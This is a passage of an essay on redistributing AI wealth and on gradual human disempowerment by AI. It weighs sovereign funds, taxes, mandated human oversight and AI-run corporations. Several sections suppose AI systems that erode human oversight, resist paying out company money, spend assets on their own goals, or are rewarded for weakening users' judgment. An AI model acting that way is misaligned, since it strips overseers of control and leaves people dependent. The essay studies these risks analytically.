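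Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimated in its announcement of the bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that a yearly payout of 5 percent from the fund could give everyone in the United States more than $1,000. A person living alone needs about $16,000 a year to stay above the official poverty line, so the fund would have to be about fifteen times larger for its payments to cover that amount. The office also said that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public's payments would shrink as the shares lost value.

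Existing shareholders would pay for the fund, and not all of them are rich. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), eight technology companies make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A retiree with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund therefore has more than $40,000 in those eight. She would lose less than half of that, because companies would have to separate their AI businesses from the rest and the public would take a stake only in the AI businesses.

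A commission of seven, including one representative of labor, would vote the public's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission could usually block a decision but not impose one. The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. That would prevent a state-run cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from slowing all the companies at once. If competition drives the companies, slowing only one would mostly send its customers to the others.

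Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

AI companies have made milder proposals. OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, and the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, cited reports that the company might donate shares to start it. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was proposing that each leading company give 5 percent. Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund, according to the Senate bill, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the company had not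 discussed a government stake with the administration.

President Trump favors government stakes too, though his officials disagree about how to use them. Fortune cited a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The administration had published no details by July. There is a precedent in the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

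The size of the stake matters. On Sanders's figures, a 5 percent stake in the same companies would pay each American about $100 a year. A stake that small would give the government a reason to want high profits from AI but too few votes to stop a dangerous decision. Butterick warns of this conflict of interest, and Ethan Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation.

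The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects to the larger stake on the related ground that putting the government in the boardroom creates perverse incentives. Butterick prefers taxes, partly because he expects the government to have to buy its shares. That objection is fair for purchased shares but doesn't apply to donated shares or to the Sanders bill.

### Depending on the state or on a company

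Kulveit and colleagues raise an objection that applies to most of these remedies. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them from taxes on AI, the state no longer depends on them. They lose their economic influence over the state and come to rely on it for their income, which it can threaten to cut. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. It solves an economic problem by relying more on the government, just as the government has less reason to serve its citizens.

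Butterick expects people to depend on AI companies instead. The companies promise abundance, and he thinks they would rather provide food, health care and transport directly than pay high taxes and let the government decide how to spend the money. He asks whose side citizens would take if a company that provided these benefits came into conflict with the government.

He also points out that the First Amendment prevents the government from denying unemployment benefits to Americans who insult it, while a company that provides benefits under a private contract could stop providing them to its critics.

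Company towns show how a company can use housing against the people who depend on it. When coal miners went on strike in Colorado in 1913, the companies evicted them from company houses, and the families spent the winter in tents. One of their camps, at Ludlow, was the site of a massacre the following spring. The miners could at least put pressure on the companies by withholding their work, whereas people who depended on an AI company for housing would have no work to withhold.

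Depending on the state is better than depending on the owners of AI while votes and courts still have force, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this force may not last. Their objection does not justify rejecting redistribution, because people without wages still need an income, and if the state does not take it from the owners, they must hope the owners will give it. The objection is better understood as a reason to design redistribution so that no single official or company can stop people's income, which would make them harder to threaten.

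Money would not replace everything that people lose with their jobs. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Nearly a quarter valued their work mainly for its social side. This matters for associational power because many people meet the colleagues they organize with at work. A basic income might give people time for politics but separate them from those colleagues.

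### Owning an asset and receiving a payment

A socialist can reply that the shifted-burden objection applies to payments but not to ownership. Someone who receives a payment must hope that it continues, while an owner has a vote and a legal claim to the income. Sanders made a similar distinction when he told Roll Call (2026) that he wanted to go further than Altman by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

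Whether ownership gives people this security depends on who can enforce it. Under the Sanders bill, citizens would own the shares together, and Congress would have to approve each payment from the fund. A person who received nothing could not sue for her share. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by Congress and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission although the law set the same limits on their dismissal.

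Alaska has tested this kind of ownership for decades. Its Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that Alaskans had no right to the rest. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans own the fund but depend on politicians for the dividend, though they can vote those politicians out.

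Shares in each citizen's name would give people a claim they could take to court. But people who need money may sell their shares. In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or gave them to investment funds that collapsed, and managers and a few investors ended up owning much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues' rule against selling shares would prevent such sales, although people in debt might wish they could sell.

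Worker ownership has a different limit. Employees of the leading AI companies already own shares in them, which makes them rich but doesn't help a clerk whom the software replaces at another firm. A cooperative of clerks could automate its own work and divide the savings, if members kept their shares after losing their jobs. Many cooperatives tie membership to employment, so they would have to change their rules. The clerks would also still have to rent their AI from someone else.

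Public ownership of computing power might give people more control than owning shares would. Anyone can keep a copy of a freely downloadable model, but running it requires chips, which Growiec and colleagues expect to stay scarce. A government that owned data centers could give every citizen an allotment of computing time to use, rent out or withhold, an idea Altman has also suggested. If companies needed this time, citizens could stop production by refusing together to rent it out, as workers can by striking. They would regain something like workers' bargaining power without having to work.

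A citizen who owns chips in a data center can't guard them herself. If the government or the operator ran them against her wishes, she would need a court to order them to stop and people willing to carry out the order. Shareholders depend on the same enforcement. Ownership gives people a stronger claim than a payment does, but the state still has to enforce that claim, so ownership doesn't fully answer the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues.

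### Winning institutions before leverage runs out

Butterick ends his essay by observing that AI companies still need people more than people need them. If so, people should use their leverage now to win institutions that will outlast it. But they have the most leverage before they have suffered much harm. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no evidence that AI had caused widespread disruption in the labor market, which makes it hard to persuade voters to take half of an industry. By the time the harm is obvious, a general strike may no longer give people leverage.

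This problem affects the timing of the proposed token tax. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but also suggest phasing it in only once AI profits reach transformative levels, to avoid discouraging innovation. A legislature could do both by passing a law now that takes effect later. But AI companies would then have years of growing profits to spend on repealing it, and nobody would yet be receiving money they would fight to keep. Sanders has complained that the companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections already hinders talks with their executives. A small tax that funds payments to people immediately, with a rate that rises as wages fall, would be harder to repeal.

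Sweden's unions tried to turn their power into ownership in the 1970s. Their economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits each year to union-controlled funds. In a company whose yearly profits equaled 10 percent of its share value, the fund would gain shares worth 2 percent of that value each year and own half the company after about 35 years. Employers campaigned fiercely against the plan. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished the funds less than a decade later.

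Swedish unions were then among the strongest in the world, so a lack of bargaining power doesn't explain the defeat. The funds would have paid nothing to individual workers, and many voters, including union members, saw little reason to defend them. Thirty-five years is also a long time to wait for control of an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

Alaska Natives used a brief period of leverage more successfully. After companies found oil on Alaska's northern coast in 1968, Native land claims helped delay the pipeline the companies needed to bring it to market. In 1971 Congress settled the claims with 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, which it placed in corporations whose shares belonged to Native people. Congress at first barred the sale of the shares for 20 years, then extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Oil companies stopped needing the settlement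 once they had their pipeline, but the Native corporations still pay dividends more than fifty years later.

The settlement had serious drawbacks. It ended Native people's other land claims and their aboriginal hunting and fishing rights, and at first it gave no shares to children born after it became law. Still, it shows that people can keep their gains after losing the leverage that won them. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the vote makes the same assumption. But the judges, officials and others who enforced the Alaska settlement belonged to a society that still needed its citizens and their trust in its laws.

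After full automation, such institutions would need other support. Large owners might leave everyone's shares alone because they want the same property law to protect them from one another. Rival politicians might compete for the votes of people who receive dividends. Both kinds of protection depend on courts that can rule against the powerful and police who will enforce those rulings. If a socialist government automated its courts and police, whoever controlled the software could take away everyone's shares.

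## Remedies that limit the power of machines, and where the two programs conflict

If everyone could lose control of AI, changing its owners would not be enough. People who see a conflict between humans and machines therefore want to limit what AI may decide and own, whoever profits from it. Kulveit and colleagues propose several such limits, along with ways to measure and strengthen human influence. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be sufficient.

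### Measuring what people still control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how much of popular culture it produces, and how far it shapes laws and security forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists their research priorities, which are to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, find the thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical, and test which remedies work. The paper adds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, even within the military, and suggests looking for it in measurements repeated over time.

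An army might record how often officers reject the targets that an AI recommends. If the rate fell from 20 percent to 1 percent over five years, the AI might have improved, or the officers might have stopped checking. The army could find out which by secretly including some recommendations it knew to be wrong.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But people could keep their own judgment in every conversation and still lose their influence over their government.

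A single measure of human influence can also fail to show who has that influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence, and notes that the scale does not specify how influence is divided among people. Suppose two towns each make 100 important decisions a year and leave 40 to AI. In one town, residents vote on the remaining 60, while in the other, the owner of the largest factory makes them all. If the score is the share of decisions that humans make, both towns get 0.6.

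The objection to relying on one number is fair but easy to answer. Governments publish figures on inequality as well as average income, and they could do the same for influence.

### Requiring a human decision

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI's autonomy in certain fields. A welfare agency might let AI recommend which payments to stop but require an official to approve each recommendation. The official might notice that a claimant missed a deadline because she was in the hospital. He could also refuse to carry out a cruel policy, or leak it to a newspaper.

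His approval means little if he has no time to think. If the AI sends him 960 recommendations in an eight-hour day, he has 30 seconds for each. Giving every case 15 minutes would take 30 officials, and an agency that bought AI to save money is unlikely to hire them.

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), some researchers who expect better alignment to make oversight unnecessary are assuming advances nobody has yet demonstrated. The paper also warns against treating users' approval as proof that they are overseeing AI well. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. If developers train AI on ratings from people whose judgment has weakened, they may reward it for weakening those people's oversight further. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* therefore recommends checking ratings against independent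 measures, such as the army's deliberate errors.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people lose the ability to govern if they stop using it. He would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even where AI would decide better. He would also give institutions that prevent long-term harm their own budgets that governments could not divert during a crisis. He accepts that this would be slow and wasteful.

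In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI's decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures are not forecasts, because they result from a feedback loop that the model assumes, in which each decision handed to AI leaves people less able to make the next one. The simulation mainly shows that a right to contest AI's decisions is of little use to people who have lost the ability to contest them.

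Slow decisions also put a country at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One lets AI make most decisions and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other requires human approval and grows by 8 percent. After 38 years, the first economy is twice as large as the second. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, limits on AI's influence are mostly stopgaps and need international coordination to last. No legislature has the authority over countries that Parliament had over English manufacturers when it passed the Factory Acts.

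How much a group loses by limiting its AI may depend on what its people insist on controlling. In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, one participant imagined two teams of people with AI. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first team would win, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

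A skeptic replied that the second team's AI, if well aligned, could do everything the first team's did and leave people to decide how to use the results. The team would lose very little by leaving that decision to people. If this is right, countries could keep control over what AI's work is for without losing much, even if they would lose too much by approving each step. But the argument assumes that the AI is well aligned, which people would find hard to judge once they had stopped checking its work.

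### Which humans do the overseeing

A critic of capitalism can object that human oversight leaves control with the people who already own and govern. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every dismissal that a warehouse's software recommends. The company can comply by giving that task to a manager whose bonus depends on cutting costs, which leaves the workers no safer from dismissal.

The law could instead specify who has oversight. One German rule gives it to the people whom the technology affects. An employer generally needs consent from a works council elected by employees before introducing technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

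Even oversight by ordinary employees could give workers some power by making their cooperation necessary again. If the law required a dispatcher to approve every automated freight train, a few hundred dispatchers could stop a country's railways, as coal miners once could. But their leverage would come from that law rather than from any need for their skill, and a government that disliked their strikes could repeal it.

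### When keeping control does harm

Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that well-aligned AI could be better in all these respects, and that refusing to hand decisions to it could be a grave mistake. He compares human decision-makers in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions.

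Suppose doctors miss 5 cancers in every 1,000 scans they read, and AI misses 2. A hospital system that reads 100,000 scans a year and lets doctors make the final decision could miss 300 more cancers than if it relied on AI. A defender of human control would have to explain to those patients what benefit justified missing their cancers.

The example is easier than most, because a hospital can later find out which patients had cancer. It can also go back to using doctors if the AI gets worse, as long as it has kept training them. Nobody can check in the same way whether AI chose the right budget or the right war. Davidson himself wants strong evidence of deep alignment first. So the objection counts against requiring human approval everywhere, but it is weaker against requiring it where people can't measure the results or reverse the decision.

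Davidson also doubts that the problem is urgent. Since disempowerment would be gradual, he expects people to understand it better as it develops and to have powerful AI to help them respond. This is plausible for early, visible harms. But if Sahoo is right that people lose the ability to govern through lack of practice, they would be less able to respond by the time they understood the problem.

### Companies that AI runs

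AI cannot build up wealth of its own if it cannot own anything. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets and its participation in markets. Davidson would want any company run entirely by AI to belong ultimately to a human, at least until there was strong evidence that the AI was aligned. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, opposes legal personhood for AI.

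Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a company that people would own and AI would run. This algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

The proposal addresses the problem of identifying which AI agent is responsible for an action. In one example, set in 2030, someone lets an AI app speed up a slow home internet connection. The app makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one was responsible.

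Under the proposal, an A-corp's human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager. The manager could then grant narrower permissions to other AI agents, such as permission to spend up to $10,000 before a certain date. A business could check an agent's permission against a public registry almost instantly, and investigators could trace the A-corp to its owner. Arbel and colleagues think too few companies would register voluntarily, so they want the law to eventually require AI agents to use A-corps when dealing with the public.

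Arbel and colleagues also want courts to be able to influence AI directly, because owners can't watch everything it does. Almost any goal requires money and computing power. If a court can take these from an A-corp, the AI that runs it has a reason to obey the law even if it doesn't care about it. The AI also has a reason to share control only with AI systems that have similar goals, since others might waste the money or commit crimes the A-corp would have to pay for. Arbel and colleagues say this requires only that AI behave as if it pursues goals, whether or not it has feelings.

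The same incentive could speed up the loss of human control. AI that protects a company's money from fines might also try to keep it from being paid out as dividends. The owner could legally take the money and close the company, but Arbel and colleagues note that a successful A-corp's owner might prefer to let the AI use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary.

Suppose an A-corp earns 100 a year and its owner lets the AI spend 5 on its own goals. If a rival's AI performs better because it is allowed to spend 10, the first owner has to match that amount or lose business. Competition could keep raising the amount AIs are allowed to spend, although no owner wanted AI to become rich.

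Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that A-corps should be compared with the alternatives. Without A-corps, the income from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also bar AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only after it has shown that it is trustworthy.

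This answer relies on voters' power to make governments act, which the dependence claim puts in doubt. The comparison with a few rich companies is also weak, because those companies' owners could own most of the A-corps too. Identifying every owner would help a socialist government find the people to tax, but it would not reduce their wealth.

A government could adopt the public registry and still require human approval for large transactions, which would keep much of the gain in accountability with less of the risk. Arbel and colleagues would consider this combination insufficient, since a human can't supervise billions of AI agents. It would still be a reasonable start, because a government can relax a limit on AI's property more easily than it can recover property that AI already controls.

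### AI delegates and better institutions

Because people may be too slow to keep up with AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests accurately and at the speed of the systems they deal with. A tenant's delegate might read a 400-page redevelopment plan overnight, find that her building would be demolished, and file an objection before the deadline.

AI delegates would reduce one advantage that rich people have, since most tenants can't afford a lawyer, but they could create a new one if landlords bought better delegates. Publicly funded delegates of equal quality would help with this, though tenants might then wonder whether their delegates would oppose the government as vigorously as they opposed a landlord. A company that supplied delegates to both sides could also influence every negotiation.

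Duvenaud pointed to a more basic limit in his interview with Wiblin, arguing that even a personal AI aligned with its user would not stop competition from driving everyone toward a bad result. Suppose 100 shops in a city each employ ten people. Each shopkeeper's AI correctly advises replacing the staff with machines, because a shop that keeps its staff will lose to the others. If all the shopkeepers follow this advice, 1,000 people lose the wages they used to spend in those shops.

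The delegates could instead negotiate an agreement among the 100 shops, perhaps faster than people could. But the employees' delegates would have little to offer if the shops no longer needed the employees. Like a lawyer rather than a union, a delegate can use whatever bargaining power a person has, but it can't supply the power that came from being needed.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research on aligning whole institutions, as well as the AI systems inside them. Such research might look for ways to pay a social media company according to how its users fare over several years, instead of how long they look at their screens. It might also study how a court system could stay answerable to citizens after AI had taken over most of its work. So far, this research agenda offers few methods that a government could use.

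Of the remedies meant to keep humans in control, aligning companies with the people they affect comes closest to the critique of capitalism. A company that answers to its shareholders is already aligned with them. To align it with its workers and neighbors as well, a government would have to change who elects its directors or what they may do for profit. Researchers who set out to control machines would then be arguing about who should control companies, as socialists have for well over a century.

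### Four imagined arrangements

The table compares four ways of organizing an economy with advanced AI under both readings. The extension reading's test is who owns and governs AI, and the displacement reading's test is whether humans keep control over it.

| Arrangement | Extension reading | Displacement reading |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly owned economy run almost wholly by AI | Success: no private owners live off what everyone else needs | Failure: people may be unable to overrule the AI |
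| A privately owned economy with strict human oversight | Failure: owners keep the profits and choose the overseers | Success: humans still make the decisions that matter |
| Equal capital grants with no limits on AI | Success: nobody starts with more capital than anyone else | Failure: AI managers may come to control what people own |
| A long halt to replacing human labor | Failure as a final goal: people still have to work for owners | Success while it lasts: institutions still need people |

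Many socialists would no longer approve of the publicly owned economy if its citizens could not redirect it. Common ownership was supposed to let people decide together what to produce. If AI produced whatever it calculated that they needed, regardless of how they voted, they would be well supplied but dependent on it.

The privately owned economy shows a weakness in the displacement reading's test. Ten owners and their managers could oversee every machine while 90 other people went hungry, and humans would still be in control. Kulveit and colleagues would hardly call that a success, since they want institutions to serve people in general. So they care about more than human control of machines, even where their remedies mostly address that.

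Davidson has suggested a version of the capital grants in which taxes on AI would fund a grant to everyone. People would have to invest the money and could spend only the returns. A grant of 200,000 that earned 5 percent a year would pay 10,000 a year. These payments would be better protected than a basic income because they would not need a new vote each year. But if AI managed everyone's investments and nobody could replace it, people would have no power over their assets, even if everyone owned the same amount.

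A long halt divides the left more than the table shows. A union whose members are about to lose their jobs would probably welcome it. So might socialists who wanted time to win public ownership while strikes still worked. Others would object that it kept people in dull or dangerous jobs that machines could do, mostly for the benefit of their employers. People who needed a medicine that AI might have discovered sooner would object too, unless the halt allowed AI to do work that humans could not.

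### Where the two programs agree

Supporters of both programs want to tax income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues would use the money partly to support people and partly to subsidize human participation in important sectors. A socialist might prefer to spend all of it on public services, but both plans would need the same tax law.

Supporters of the two programs can also agree on slowing deployment, though for different reasons. Dockworkers seek bans on automated cranes to keep their jobs and bargaining power. A safety researcher may welcome such a ban because it leaves people able to stop the port. Both groups could support the same contract without settling their dispute about capitalism.

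Both programs also want ownership to stay with humans. Socialists don't want private owners to monopolize AI, but they would gain nothing if AI systems owned themselves. Sahoo would restrict corporations' political speech and limit the flow of money between different parts of society, so that economic power could not buy political influence. These proposals would also appeal to the left, although he derives them from a theory of institutional decay.

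The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* combines the two programs. Its first theme is keeping humans in charge, and the Future of Life Institute says people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Its second theme is avoiding concentration of power. One supporter's warning about extraordinary power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines" fits both complaints.

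Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that the declaration's supporters included the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labor unions and faith groups. This is good evidence that the language of human control can unite people who disagree about class. It is weaker evidence that they could govern together, because they signed general principles and would still have to agree on a tax rate and on who should own the data centers.

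### Where they conflict

Many critics of capitalism have hoped, as Marx did, that machines would free people from most of their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the danger begins when human labor is no longer needed. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether a factory that runs without workers is an achievement or a warning.

Shorter working hours might satisfy both programs for a while. Suppose AI can do half the work of a firm with 100 employees who work 40 hours a week. The firm could dismiss 50 of them, or keep all 100 for 20 hours each at the same weekly pay. In the second case, everyone gains free time and the firm still needs its workers, as long as AI can't do the other half. But its wage bill stays the same while a rival that dismisses 50 people cuts its own in half, so a law would have to bind both firms. The compromise also gets weaker as AI improves, because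 people who work only one hour a week have plenty of free time but may not be able to put much pressure on anyone by striking.

The programs also conflict over whether existing owners are allies. Limiting AI quickly requires help from some of the people who run the leading AI companies, and they have a reason to give it because they too could lose control to AI. Socialists regard many of the same people as opponents. The declaration would hold executives criminally liable for certain egregious harms, a demand that may appeal more to voters than to executives.

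Suppose the heads of five AI companies offered to accept strict limits on what AI may own and decide, as long as the government left their shares alone. Someone worried mainly about machines would have good reason to accept, because people might never recover control once they lost it, whereas a later government could still tax the shares. A socialist would doubt that a later government would do so, because the owners' political influence would keep growing while their workers' leverage shrank. She might therefore insist on winning a public stake first, which would risk letting the companies race ahead in the meantime.

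The case for accepting the bargain is stronger if dangerous AI is close and elections still work well, but weaker if the limits would be hard to enforce, because the public would have given up its claim to the shares in return for promises that might not be kept. Either side could improve the bargain by asking for a small public stake that grew automatically as wages fell. The owners would then have to decide how much wealth to give up for protection from their own machines.
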